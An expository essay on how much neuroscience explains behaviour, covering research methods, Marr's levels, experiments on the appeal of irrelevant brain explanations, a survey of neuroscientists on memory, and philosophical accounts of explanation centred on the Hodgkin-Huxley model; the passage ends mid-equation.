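# How Much of Behaviour Neuroscience Explains, and What Counts as an Explanation in Brain Science

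## What it would mean for neuroscience to explain behaviour

Neuroscience is the study of the nervous system, which includes the brain, the spinal cord and the nerves in the rest of the body. One of its main aims is to explain behaviour, which in the broadest sense is whatever a whole animal or person does. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) quotes two narrower definitions. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen defined behaviour as all the movements of an intact animal. A later definition, based on a survey of working scientists, also counts keeping still, provided that the organism itself coordinates the response.

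If a woman at a desk reaches for a cup and we ask why, a muscle physiologist would say that nerve cells in her spinal cord made the muscles of her shoulder, arm and hand contract in a certain order. This explains how her arm moved, but not where the command came from. *Targeting grasp-related cortical areas for intracortical brain-machine interfaces* describes how people with paralysed limbs have reached and grasped while a device passed electric current into their muscles.

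A circuit neuroscientist would start further up. *Arm-hand BOOST (AHA-BOOST) therapy to improve recovery of the upper limb*, which describes a treatment for stroke patients, uses a cup as its example. The anterior intraparietal area, a region towards the back of the brain, processes the size of the cup and sends the result forward to a region called F5. F5 stores hand actions, and matching an action to the cup shapes the fingers before they touch it. Treviño, Arias-Carrión and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroscience of Behavior*, describe voluntary movement more broadly as the joint product of spinal cord, brainstem, cortex and cerebellum.

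A psychologist would explain a woman's reach for a cup by saying that she was thirsty and believed there was tea in it. Or perhaps she was not thirsty, and wanted a moment to think before answering an awkward question. Her arm might move in much the same way in both cases.

Someone who knew a woman's habits might explain why she reaches for her cup by saying that she has drunk tea at that desk at eleven every morning for years and now does it with little thought. Habit probably explains a good deal of daily life. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing and how far it was habitual or intended. By these reports, habit started 65% of the behaviours, and 76% were in line with the person's intentions. Since the two figures add up to 141%, at least 41% of the behaviours must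 have been both. People may be wrong about what prompted their actions, but the overlap is a reason not to treat habit and intention as rival explanations.

The puzzle of how such answers fit together is very old. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates, awaiting execution in prison, imagines someone explaining why he sits there by describing his bones, his joints and the sinews that bend his legs. He says the real cause is that the Athenians judged it best to condemn him and he judged it best to stay. Without that judgement, his bones and sinews would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago. A neuroscientist would reply that his judgement also happened in his brain, so a physical explanation could include it. It is still disputed whether such an explanation would replace talk of judgement or only describe the same judgement in other terms.

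Part of the trouble is that people usually ask the question without saying exactly what they want explained. If they mean "why the cup and not the glass beside it?", the answer is the tea. If they mean "why did her fingers open to that width?", the answer is the size of the cup and how her brain uses it. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) make the same point in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* with the sinking of the Titanic, which an observer can explain by the iceberg, an engineer by the poor rivets and a historian by the missing binoculars. All three explanations can be true without being equally good answers to a particular question.

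### Neurons, and how researchers observe and alter them

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the nervous system, and a human brain has roughly 86 billion of them. A neuron maintains a small voltage across its outer membrane. When its inputs push that voltage past a threshold, the neuron produces a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and runs along a fibre to other cells. One neuron affects the next at a junction called a synapse. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and most neuroscientists think this is a large part of how animals learn.

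A circuit is a connected set of neurons said to carry out a particular function. Its boundaries depend partly on what the researcher wants to explain, because one neuron can belong to several circuits. Mace and colleagues compare such a neuron to a drummer who plays in both a rock band and a jazz quartet.

Researchers study how the brain produces behaviour through recording, imaging and stimulation, which give different kinds of evidence. Recording usually means placing fine electrodes near neurons to pick up their spikes. In *Distinct Neural Modes Carry Information About Attempted Grasp Timing and Force*, two men paralysed by spinal injuries tried to grip with a steady or changing force while electrodes recorded from brain areas that serve movement and touch. Although their hands could not grip, the spiking changed with the task, and patterns across many neurons carried information about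 when the men were trying to grip and how hard. Electrodes can follow single cells from one millisecond to the next, but only the few cells close by. A recording also shows only that some activity accompanies a behaviour, not whether the activity causes it.

Imaging covers the whole brain but is much coarser. The most common method, functional magnetic resonance imaging, measures changes in blood oxygen that lag neural activity by several seconds, and each point in the image reflects the activity of a great many neurons. *MOTUM*, which presents a system for tracking movement inside a scanner, compared brain activity in seven volunteers when they reached out to grasp and when they kept still. During the reaching trials, regions associated with reaching and grasping, including the anterior intraparietal area, were more active on both sides of the brain, while the main motor areas were more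 active only on the side opposite the moving hand. When the volunteers could see the hand, visual areas were also more active.

Stimulation changes the brain instead of measuring it. Researchers can pass current through an implanted electrode or hold a magnetic coil against the head. In animals, they can also use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a flash switches them on or off. The results can depend on small details. According to *Superficial Ventral Premotor Pathways to Primary Motor Cortex Shape the Temporal Coordination*, turning the magnetic coil may be enough to single out the neurons that serve a precise finger grip from those that serve a whole-hand grip. Stimulation is one form of intervention, which means changing one part of a system to see what else changes. An intervention that removes or silences a part is called an ablation or, in a brain,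 a lesion.

### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose design borrows loosely from this picture of the brain. It consists of many simple units, and each unit outputs a number, its activation. To work out its activation, a unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed rule:

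activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the rule. A common rule is to keep the total if it is positive and output zero otherwise. With this rule, a unit that receives 3 and 1, with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of zero, outputs 0.5. If the second input rises to 2, the total falls below zero and the unit outputs zero.

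Programmers start with random weights and run a training procedure that repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The trained network may do its task very well without anyone knowing how. Its makers are then in roughly the position of a neuroscientist studying a brain, except that they can read every activation, change any weight and run the same input again under identical conditions. A weight is at best a crude counterpart of a synapse, and most artificial units do not spike.

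### Marr's three levels of analysis

A complete list of activations or spikes would still leave much unexplained. David Marr, a British scientist who worked on vision, argued that understanding an information-processing system requires answering three separate questions: what problem it solves and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. His example was a supermarket cash register.

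The cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. If a customer returns an item, the refund should cancel the price. Marr pointed out that only addition meets all these conditions. This is an explanation at the level of the computation, which can be described without referring to anything inside the machine.

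The register could use different procedures to add prices. It might store them as decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum passes nine, or it might use binary numerals, which would change the details of the procedure. Its parts could be gears or transistors. A child with a pencil can follow the same procedure with none of the same parts, so the procedure does not determine the parts. Knowing the parts is also not enough to identify the procedure.

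When she reaches for the cup, the problem is to bring her hand to it and grasp it without spilling or undue effort. Her brain might solve this by planning the hand's whole path in advance, or by starting roughly and correcting the path by sight. An onlooker would see little difference between the two methods unless somebody moved the cup halfway through the reach. The physical answer is the regions, neurons and muscles already described.

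Not every phenomenon needs all three answers to the same degree. The afterimage that follows a glance at a light bulb is explained mainly by the physical parts of the eye. But any account of why a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations has to mention that the drawing fits two solid shapes equally well, which is a fact about the problem. Mace and colleagues caution that Marr's levels are kinds of question and have nothing to do with size, so the answer about physical parts may concern molecules in one case and whole brain regions in another.

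Marr thought that researchers should first ask what problem a system solves, and he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Krakauer and colleagues add that bats fly without feathers. They complain that neuroscientists with powerful new tools tend to start with the parts and treat behaviour as an afterthought.

### Three claims about the brain and behaviour

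People who say that neuroscience explains behaviour may mean any of three things, and arguments about the subject often shift from one meaning to another.

One claim is that behaviour depends on the brain. Hardly any scientists dispute this. Damage to the motor cortex, for instance, can severely impair a person's ability to move single fingers. Strictly, the claim should be about the whole nervous system, since, as Treviño and colleagues note, circuits in the spinal cord can produce the rhythm of walking or scratching without any signal from the brain. But dependence is not enough for an explanation, since the woman's reach also depended on her heart, and no one would look to cardiology to explain it.

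Another claim, that neuroscientists can now say how the brain produces a given behaviour, is true of some behaviours. Krakauer and colleagues count the explanation of how a barn owl locates a sound in the dark among the successes, which covers the problem, the procedure and the neurons. They call the understanding of how a roundworm's nervous system produces its behaviour frustratingly incomplete, although researchers have mapped its every neuron and connection. Reaching falls somewhere between. Researchers know many of the regions involved and a good deal about what the neurons there respond to, but *Kinematics-based assessment of reaching and grasping movements in LRN ablated animals* describes the circuit mechanisms behind skilled forelimb movements as still incompletely understood.

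The most ambitious claim, which is disputed, is that neural facts explain behaviour in general better than beliefs, habits, bodies or circumstances do. Its strong form, which Mace and colleagues associate with the philosopher John Bickle, holds that explanations should refer only to cells and molecules, and that larger-scale mechanisms have no causal effects of their own. The argument for this view is that researchers can change what animals do by intervening on cells and molecules, which is good evidence that some causes of behaviour are at that level.

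Parkinson's disease is one of the critics' better examples. Patients move slowly because they have lost the chemical dopamine, and drugs that raise dopamine partly reverse the slowness for a time. Doctors therefore know the cause and can act on it, but Krakauer and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why less dopamine should mean slower movement. They say the start of an answer came from behavioural experiments, which suggested that patients weigh effort and accuracy differently and so have less implicit motivation to move fast. Other researchers found neurons in mice whose activity tracked the vigour of movement only after that, and showed that silencing these neurons made movement less vigorous.

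This argument is persuasive about how research succeeds, but less so about what a finished explanation must contain. A defender of the strong claim can accept that researchers learned from psychology where to look and still hold that the neurons, once found, explain the behaviour. Treviño and colleagues describe a case that is harder for the defender to accommodate, because the fact that explains the change in behaviour lies outside the nervous system. Young infants make stepping movements and later stop. They stop because their legs have become too heavy, not because the brain has suppressed the movement, and the stepping returns when water supports the legs.

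A researcher can reject the strong claim and still value the methods that go with it. Mace and colleagues argue that intervening on cells is indispensable to studying memory, but that explaining memory in terms of cells alone is premature and probably insufficient.

The view that neuroscience's explanatory successes are real but narrower than popular accounts suggest concerns the second and third of these claims. It assumes that behaviour depends on the nervous system. On this view, the behaviours for which neuroscientists can explain how they are produced are fewer, simpler or more tightly specified than the public tends to suppose, and neural facts are often only one part of the best explanation of what a person did. How narrow the successes are depends on whether the standard is predicting new cases, controlling the behaviour, finding the mechanism or saying what the brain computes and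 why.

### Behaviour and experience

Explaining what someone does is a different task from explaining why doing it feels like anything, and this section covers only the first. The best-known statement of the difference is in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (1995). He called problems of how a system performs some function "easy", because specifying a mechanism that performs the function solves them. His list of easy problems in *The hard problem of consciousness*, a version of the same text, includes the deliberate control of behaviour. He meant "easy" only by comparison, and guessed that the details would take a century or two to work out. The "hard" problem is why any of this activity comes with experience at all. He illustrated the distinction with an interview in which the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed to leave subjective feelings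 aside and study something more tractable, such as a person's ability to notice a cup of cappuccino, say what it is and take it when offered.

Not everyone accepts the division. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett says it misdirects attention, and compares Chalmers to an imaginary vitalist who classes reproduction, growth and development as the easy problems of life. The science is also unsettled. *Consciousness in the Brain*, a review of current theories, concludes that none of them yet provides a complete explanation, and that they differ even in what they are meant to explain. But in the case of the woman at the desk, the dispute doesn't affect the question of why her arm moved. Chalmers and Dennett could both accept a mechanism as the answer to that question and still disagree about whether it left out the taste of the tea.

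## What the public and neuroscientists think brain science explains

Some of the best evidence on what popular accounts say about neuroscience comes from British newspapers. O'Connor, Rees and Joffe (2012), in *Neuroscience in the Public Sphere*, collected 2,931 articles on brain research that six national dailies printed between 2000 and 2010, and recorded which subjects each article covered. Ways to improve or protect the brain came up most often, in 43% of articles. Mental disorders, including dementia and addiction, came up in 36%. The newspapers also applied brain research to raising children, antisocial behaviour, differences between men and women, romantic love, business, politics and religion.

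Much of this coverage was advice. In 2005 the *Daily Mail* told its readers that regular crosswords and sudoku could take up to 14 years off the apparent age of their brains. Other articles used the brain to explain behaviour, and O'Connor and colleagues found that newspapers often treated the brain activity associated with something as a full explanation of it. Journalists also stretched narrow laboratory findings to cover complicated historical events. The *Daily Telegraph* used research on how religious belief dulls pain to explain how martyrs endure torture. The *Daily Mail* attributed the tenacity of Winston Churchill and Emmeline Pankhurst to a gene linked to stubbornness, which they supposedly carried, though presumably so did many people who never became leaders.

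Phrases such as "the teenage brain" and "the criminal brain" were also common, and implied that everyone in each group had the same type of brain. One article described a couple who quarrel under stress because she wants to talk and he would rather watch football, and attributed this to differences in how their brains are organised. This explanation is close to the most ambitious of the three claims about the brain, since it leaves out what the couple think about each other.

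Both journalists and academics have made grand claims for neuroscience. An editorial in *The Economist* suggested that neuroscience might gut the concept of human nature before genetics did. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* quotes the editorial and adds that many academics have been just as enthusiastic. Exaggeration can also begin with researchers. *Smart Drugs “As Common As Coffee”* describes a study of reporting on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, in which Gonon and colleagues found that the media often accurately repeated scientists' own optimistic extrapolations from preliminary data.

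O'Connor and colleagues had too many newspaper articles to compare each one with the research behind it, so they could not measure how far the press exaggerated. Readers also may not believe what they read. The same group later interviewed members of the public and reported in The Psychologist that people often mentioned brain training when asked what they associated with brain research. Advice about brain training seems to have reached the public, but this doesn't show whether people also accept brain-based accounts of love or crime.

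### The appeal of an irrelevant brain sentence

People might like brain explanations simply because they are good explanations. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested a less flattering possibility, that neuroscience makes an explanation more satisfying even when it is irrelevant. One of the findings they asked people to think about was the "curse of knowledge". People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. A circular explanation of this might be:

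> People get this wrong because they are poor at estimating what others know.

The same explanation with a brain sentence might be:

> People get this wrong because they are poor at estimating what others know. Scans show that areas at the front of the brain become active when people consider their own knowledge.

The longer version sounds better informed, but it still doesn't explain why people guess too high rather than too low. A real explanation would be that people find it hard to set aside their own knowledge when they imagine someone who lacks it. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the neuroscience added in the original experiment was irrelevant mainly because it restated the finding in terms of the brain.

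Weisberg and colleagues paired 18 findings of this kind with either a good or a circular explanation, and presented each explanation with or without the brain text. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. The brain text raised the ratings of circular explanations among 81 novices and 22 students taking a neuroscience class, but not among 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when they came with irrelevant neuroscience.

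Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, pointed out that the original neuroscience text sat in the middle of the explanation, where it may have made the circularity harder to notice. They moved it to the end and asked 91 students to rate the explanations on a seven-point scale. Irrelevant neuroscience still raised ratings by 0.88 of a point, for good and circular explanations alike. This was larger than the 0.70-point difference between good and circular explanations.

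When the researchers repeated the comparison with 90 students, the neuroscience raised ratings by 0.48 of a point and a good explanation raised them by 0.80, so the earlier figures are weak evidence that students cared more about brains than about logic. The second experiment also tested whether people simply prefer longer explanations. Irrelevant social science of about the same length as the neuroscience raised ratings by only 0.18 of a point, which could have been chance. Students who did well on tests of analytical thinking were better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but there was little sign that they were less swayed by the neuroscience.

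### Brain images and other technical detail

For some years, brain images were thought to mislead readers more than written neuroscience did. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave 156 students three invented news articles, one with a brain image, one with a bar chart and one with no picture. One article contained the faulty argument that watching television improves arithmetic because both activate the temporal lobe. Students rated the reasoning as soundest when an article had a brain image. In another experiment, 128 students gave higher ratings to articles with a brain image than to articles with an equally colourful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain, although this difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

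McCabe and Castel then gave 108 students a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect criminals. Students who saw a brain image beside the article agreed more strongly that scans could work as lie detectors. The standardised effects in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40, small to medium by the usual convention.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on this work but had trouble reproducing it. They repeated the BBC experiment ten times, with 1,971 people. Combining their results with the original data, they estimated that a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 of a point on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original experiment. They concluded that the image had little or no influence. They also repeated Weisberg's experiment five times and found the effect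 again. When they combined these results with the original data, the estimated effect of brain words on bad explanations was 0.40 of a point on a seven-point scale.

A likely reason for the difference is that the articles in the image experiments were already about the brain, so a picture could add little. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested something close to this in their first experiment. Adding a brain image to the brain text raised ratings by a further 0.05 points, an effect indistinguishable from zero.

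Michael and colleagues noted that McCabe and Castel had not overstated their findings about how persuasive brain images are, but that many others had. One education journal, for example, stated that brain images make educators and scientists more likely to believe what they read, although everyone in the original experiments was an undergraduate.

In a third experiment, with 96 students, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested whether irrelevant detail from other sciences makes an explanation as convincing as irrelevant neuroscience does. Students rated explanations with neuroscience 0.33 of a point higher than those with material from genetics, biochemistry, physics, mathematics and other hard sciences, and 0.53 higher than those with social science. The researchers suspect that people regard the brain as the engine of the mind, and so take any mention of it as giving a cause of what the mind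 does.

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in a paper quoted on the linguistics blog Language Log, argued that the appeal of neuroscience is one case of a more general preference for reductive detail, meaning detail about smaller parts or more basic processes. Väth and colleagues report that people in the 2016 study preferred explanations with such detail in several sciences, even though it was irrelevant. Irrelevant chemistry, for instance, might make an explanation in biology seem better than it is.

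This could fit the results of Fernandez-Duque and colleagues if people like detail from the level they think of as just below the thing explained. They can't simply prefer more basic detail, because genes and molecules are more basic than brain regions and the students found them less persuasive. The general effect may also be fragile. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce it in three online experiments whose plans they had registered in advance, using materials similar or identical to the originals. They suggest that the effect is weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time.

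The effect of neuroscience in particular has more support. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 people, which found a mild effect on laypeople's ratings. In Väth and colleagues' own online study of 430 people, from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise.

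Their classroom results were different. Over more than a decade, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The brain text lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the rating of the circular one. This may be due more to the choice of finding than to the students. In the online study, ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment that uses a single finding could easily mislead.

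On balance, adding an irrelevant sentence about neuroscience probably makes an explanation somewhat more satisfying to people without training, so the popularity of brain explanations is weak evidence of their quality. The experiments are not evidence against brain explanations, however, because the researchers deliberately used irrelevant neuroscience.

### What neuroscientists believe about memory

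Specialists are less easily impressed by irrelevant neuroscience, but they can still disagree about what relevant neuroscience has explained, as with memory. In *What is memory?*, Poo and colleagues (2016) wrote of a "clear consensus" that the brain stores a memory in particular groups of synapses. Yet in the abstract, they called the mechanism of memory one of the great unsolved problems of biology.

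*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists that checked whether there was a consensus on how the brain stores long-term memories. Thirty-three respondents came from a list made up mainly of authors who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and 279 had appeared in the abstracts of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. In the survey, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory rests mainly on lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of their synapses, rather than on molecular details or the fine structure inside cells.

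Respondents agreed much less about what this implies. The researchers asked whether someone with sufficiently advanced methods could read a specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a perfect static snapshot of a brain, complete down to its molecules. Of the respondents, 45.6% thought so and 32.1% did not. Many thought the reader would also need recordings of the brain's changing activity, or information about the animal's experiences. Most agreed that the snapshot could leave out the atomic details of molecules but not structures about half a thousandth of a millimetre across. They did not agree on which features between those sizes mattered.

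The survey also asked how likely it was that a brain preserved with chemicals and then frozen, under ideal conditions, would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median represents few respondents well. The median was 30% among the engram experts and 50% in the conference group, though there were so few experts that the difference could be due to chance. Respondents also tended to expect their colleagues to give answers close to their own, a tendency perhaps related to the curse of knowledge.

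The median neuroscientist surveyed expected a working digital copy of a roundworm's brain that behaved just like the original around 2045, a mouse's around 2065 and a human's around 2125. Respondents evidently did not think the existing map of the roundworm's nervous system was enough to build a copy.

It is uncertain how well the answers represent neuroscientists in general. Only 12.1% of the engram experts and 7.3% of the conference group responded to the invitation, though they were offered $75 and $20 respectively, and about a quarter of those who started did not finish. The invitation gave no details of the questions, so people are less likely to have taken part because of strong views on preserved brains. Some who agreed that connections store memories commented that it could "go either way" or that their answer was "wild speculation", so the 70.5% figure probably overstates how sure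 they were.

A better sample would show more accurately what neuroscientists believe and how confident they are, but not whether they are right. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, reported that the synaptic view dominated the field and that the vast majority of studies supported a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence was still missing. A layperson has good reason to take the majority view of specialists seriously. But the specialists are mostly judging from the same published experiments, including those in which researchers switch memory cells on and off in mice. If those experiments are misleading, they will have misled many respondents in the same way, and a survey would not reveal the mistake.

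## Standards for judging an explanation in brain science

An explanation can please readers, convince most specialists and still be wrong, so philosophers of science have looked for standards that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, separates the feeling of understanding from the explanation itself, whose quality depends on how it relates to the thing explained. Philosophers disagree about what this relation should be. Much of their argument has been about the equations that the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to describe how a nerve fibre produces a spike. Hardly anyone doubts that the equations work, but philosophers disagree about whether they explain the spike or only describe it very well.

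### The Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse

Hodgkin and Huxley worked on the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre wide enough to take an electrode inside it. They held the voltage across its membrane at a series of fixed values, measured the current at each, and worked out how much of it came from sodium ions, from potassium ions and from everything else. (Ions are electrically charged atoms.) They then wrote an equation for the total:

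I = C dV/dt + gₖ n⁴ (V − Vₖ) + gₙₐ m³h (V − Vₙₐ) + gₗ (V − Vₗ)

Here V is the voltage inside the fibre relative to the outside, and I is the total current through a patch of membrane. The membrane stores charge, and C dV/dt is the current that changes the amount stored, where C is the membrane's capacitance and dV/dt is how fast the voltage changes. The other three terms are the currents of potassium, sodium and a small "leak" of other ions. Each is a version of Ohm's law, in which the current equals the conductance (how easily the ions pass) multiplied by the voltage that drives them.

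For potassium, Vₖ is the voltage at which the ions have no net tendency to enter or leave the fibre, about −77 millivolts in the squid, so V − Vₖ measures the push on them. The maximum potassium conductance is gₖ, and n, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of it is available at a given moment. Because the equation uses the fourth power of n, a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 makes the conductance sixteen times greater. Sodium has two such numbers, m and h. A rise in m increases its conductance, and a fall in h shuts it off. Vₙₐ, the corresponding voltage for sodium, is about +50 millivolts, so sodium ions have a strong tendency to enter when the fibre is at rest, at about −65 millivolts.

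Each of these numbers follows an equation of its own. The one for n is:

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

The rate α moves n towards 1 and the rate β moves it towards 0. Both depend on the voltage, and Hodgkin and Huxley chose formulas for them that fitted their measurements.

A spike occurs because m changes faster than h and n. When an input raises the voltage far enough, m rises almost at once, which lets sodium in. The sodium raises the voltage further, which raises m further, so the voltage climbs rapidly towards +50 millivolts. Within about a millisecond, h has fallen, which stops the sodium, and n has risen, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their formulas to currents at fixed voltages, not to travelling spikes, but used them to calculate that a spike should travel along the axon at 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2 metres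 per second.

Hodgkin and Huxley could not say why the numbers m, h and n in their model respond to voltage as they do. The cause is ion channels, proteins in the membrane with gates that open and close. Researchers matched the three numbers to features of those gates only years later. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, points out that Hodgkin and Huxley insisted their model was not an explanation.

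### Derivation from laws

Many philosophers of the 1950s set a demanding standard for explanation. Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws of nature and the conditions at the time. His view is attractive because anyone can check a derivation, and a successful one shows that the event was to be expected. Craver says the Hodgkin-Huxley model seems to be a dream case for this view, because the features of the spike can be derived from laws of physics and chemistry together with facts about the axon.

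The main objection is that people can often derive a thing without explaining it. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, gives the example of a barometer, which predicts sunny weather but does not explain it. A less obvious example is Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

λ = 3645.6 × k²/(k² − 4)

If k is 3, the formula gives 6,562 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. If k is 4, it gives 4,861, the blue-green line. Both are correct, but the formula doesn't explain why hydrogen emits light at those wavelengths and not others.

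Hodgkin and Huxley's formulas for α and β, on which the shape of the spike depends, summarise measurements, as Balmer's formula does. A follower of Hempel could say that Balmer's formula is not a law because it only summarises measurements, but that objection would also apply to the formulas for α and β. Craver admits that examples can't settle the matter, since a stubborn opponent could insist that Balmer's formula does explain the spectrum. His practical reason for wanting more than such a formula is that someone who knows why a regularity holds also knows when it will fail, and so has more control.

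Some of his evidence comes from chimpanzees. Daniel Povinelli gave seven of them a stick and a clear tube containing a peanut, with a trap on one side. Three learned to push the stick in at the end farthest from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept doing this. If Povinelli interpreted this correctly, they had learned a rule that worked but didn't understand what the trap did.

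### Mechanisms and their parts

Craver's alternative goes back to a paper he published in 2000 with Peter Machamer and Lindley Darden. On their account, scientists explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, meaning the parts, what the parts do, and how they are organised to produce it. For the spike, the parts include the ions, the channels and the membrane. This account fits how biologists work, and it rules out using a barometer to explain the weather, because the barometer has no part in producing it.

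Craver also requires the parts to be real. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply that way, so the sticks don't explain how people do it. He calls an account of how something might work a "how-possibly" model. He is wary of words like "encode" and "process", which may hide that nobody knows what a part does. He calls an incomplete account of a mechanism a sketch. In his view, the Hodgkin-Huxley model was a sketch in 1952 and gradually became an explanation as researchers discovered the details of the ion channels.

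In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for deciding which parts belong to a mechanism. A part belongs if changing it changes what the whole system does, and if putting the system to work changes what the part does. The hand area of the motor cortex passes the test for finger movements, because stimulating it moves the fingers and asking someone to move her fingers makes it more active. The liver fails the test for reaching for a cup of tea, because liver failure would eventually stop a person from reaching, but reaching has little effect on the liver. Critics reply that nobody can change the reach without changing some of the parts that make it up. If so, the second half of the test does not involve a separate intervention.

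David Kaplan and Craver later extended the account to mathematical models. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2015) quotes their rule that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts of the mechanism, their activities or their organisation, and that the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. Kaplan adds that, among models that meet this rule, those with more relevant detail explain better.

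Whether Hodgkin and Huxley's model passes depends on how strictly the rule is applied. Kaplan has written that it is enough for at least one variable to match at least one part, and for some of the causal relations to match. Their model probably passes on that reading, since sodium and potassium ions are real and carry the currents in the equation. It fails if the gates must also match real parts.

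The philosopher Arnon Levy thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is stronger for leaving out the molecules. According to *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?*, the omission is deliberate and is meant to explain the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many small events. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, argues that the critics have misread Hodgkin and Huxley and that the model is both causal and, in an important sense, explanatory.

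Levy and Craver are each right about different questions. The equations give a good answer to why the voltage inside the fibre briefly becomes positive, which is that sodium rushes in. But they don't explain why the sodium current then shuts off, since they contain only a name for this process, h, and a formula for its speed.

### Causes that make a difference

James Woodward's account, interventionism, also starts from causes but does not require a list of parts. For Woodward, to explain something is to show how it would have been different if the things it depends on had been different. A barometer's reading does not explain the weather, because moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. An explanation is deeper if it answers more of these what-if questions.

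The Hodgkin-Huxley equations can be used to predict the effects of quite a few changes. If an experimenter halves the sodium in the water around the axon, Vₙₐ falls by about 17 millivolts, so the spike should be smaller, and it is. The equations can't predict what a mutation in a channel protein would do, because they contain nothing about proteins. On Woodward's account, they are still an explanation, though a limited one.

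A weakness of Woodward's account is that someone can know what makes a difference without knowing how it does so. A person who knows which switch controls a light can answer several what-if questions without knowing anything about wiring. Woodward can reply that someone who understood the wiring could answer more of them, but then the best explanations on his account will often be descriptions of mechanisms.

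It can also be difficult to find out what depends on what. Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, describes a small network in which neuron A inhibits neurons B and C, and C also inhibits B. If an experimenter silences A, B should become more active. But C also becomes more active and inhibits B, so B may not change at all, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that A has no effect on B. Holding C steady would reveal A's effect, so this doesn't refute Woodward, but the experimenter would first have to know about C.

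### Explanations that leave out the parts

Some scientists and philosophers think a model can explain behaviour without referring to parts at all. Their favourite example needs only two forefingers. Most people can wag them from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, or in mirror image, so that the tips meet and part. As the fingers speed up, the parallel movement breaks down and only the mirror-image movement remains. In 1985, Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with an equation:

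E(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ

The angle φ is 0° when the fingers move in mirror image and 180° when they move in parallel. E is like the height of a landscape, and the fingers' coordination settles in a valley as a ball would after rolling downhill. There is always a valley at 0°, but there is one at 180° only if b/a is greater than 1/4. This ratio falls as the fingers speed up, so the valley at 180° disappears above a certain speed.

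Ross quotes Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero, who hold that dynamical models are sufficient explanations if they describe what happens and predict what would have happened in other circumstances. Kaplan and Craver object that variables like φ only describe the behaviour. Ross believes that some explanations in neuroscience are not mechanistic, but she agrees that defenders of dynamical models have relied too much on successful prediction. The finger model seems to explain why the parallel movement collapses at a certain speed instead of gradually getting worse. It doesn't explain why b/a falls as speed increases, which presumably involves nerves and muscles.

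Ross has a stronger example. So-called Class I neurons can fire very slowly when their input is just strong enough, and fire faster as it grows. They do this even though their channels differ greatly. Describing the channels of each neuron might explain why that neuron behaves this way, but not why they all do. Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell showed that, near the threshold for firing, models of all these neurons reduce to the same equation:

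dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)I

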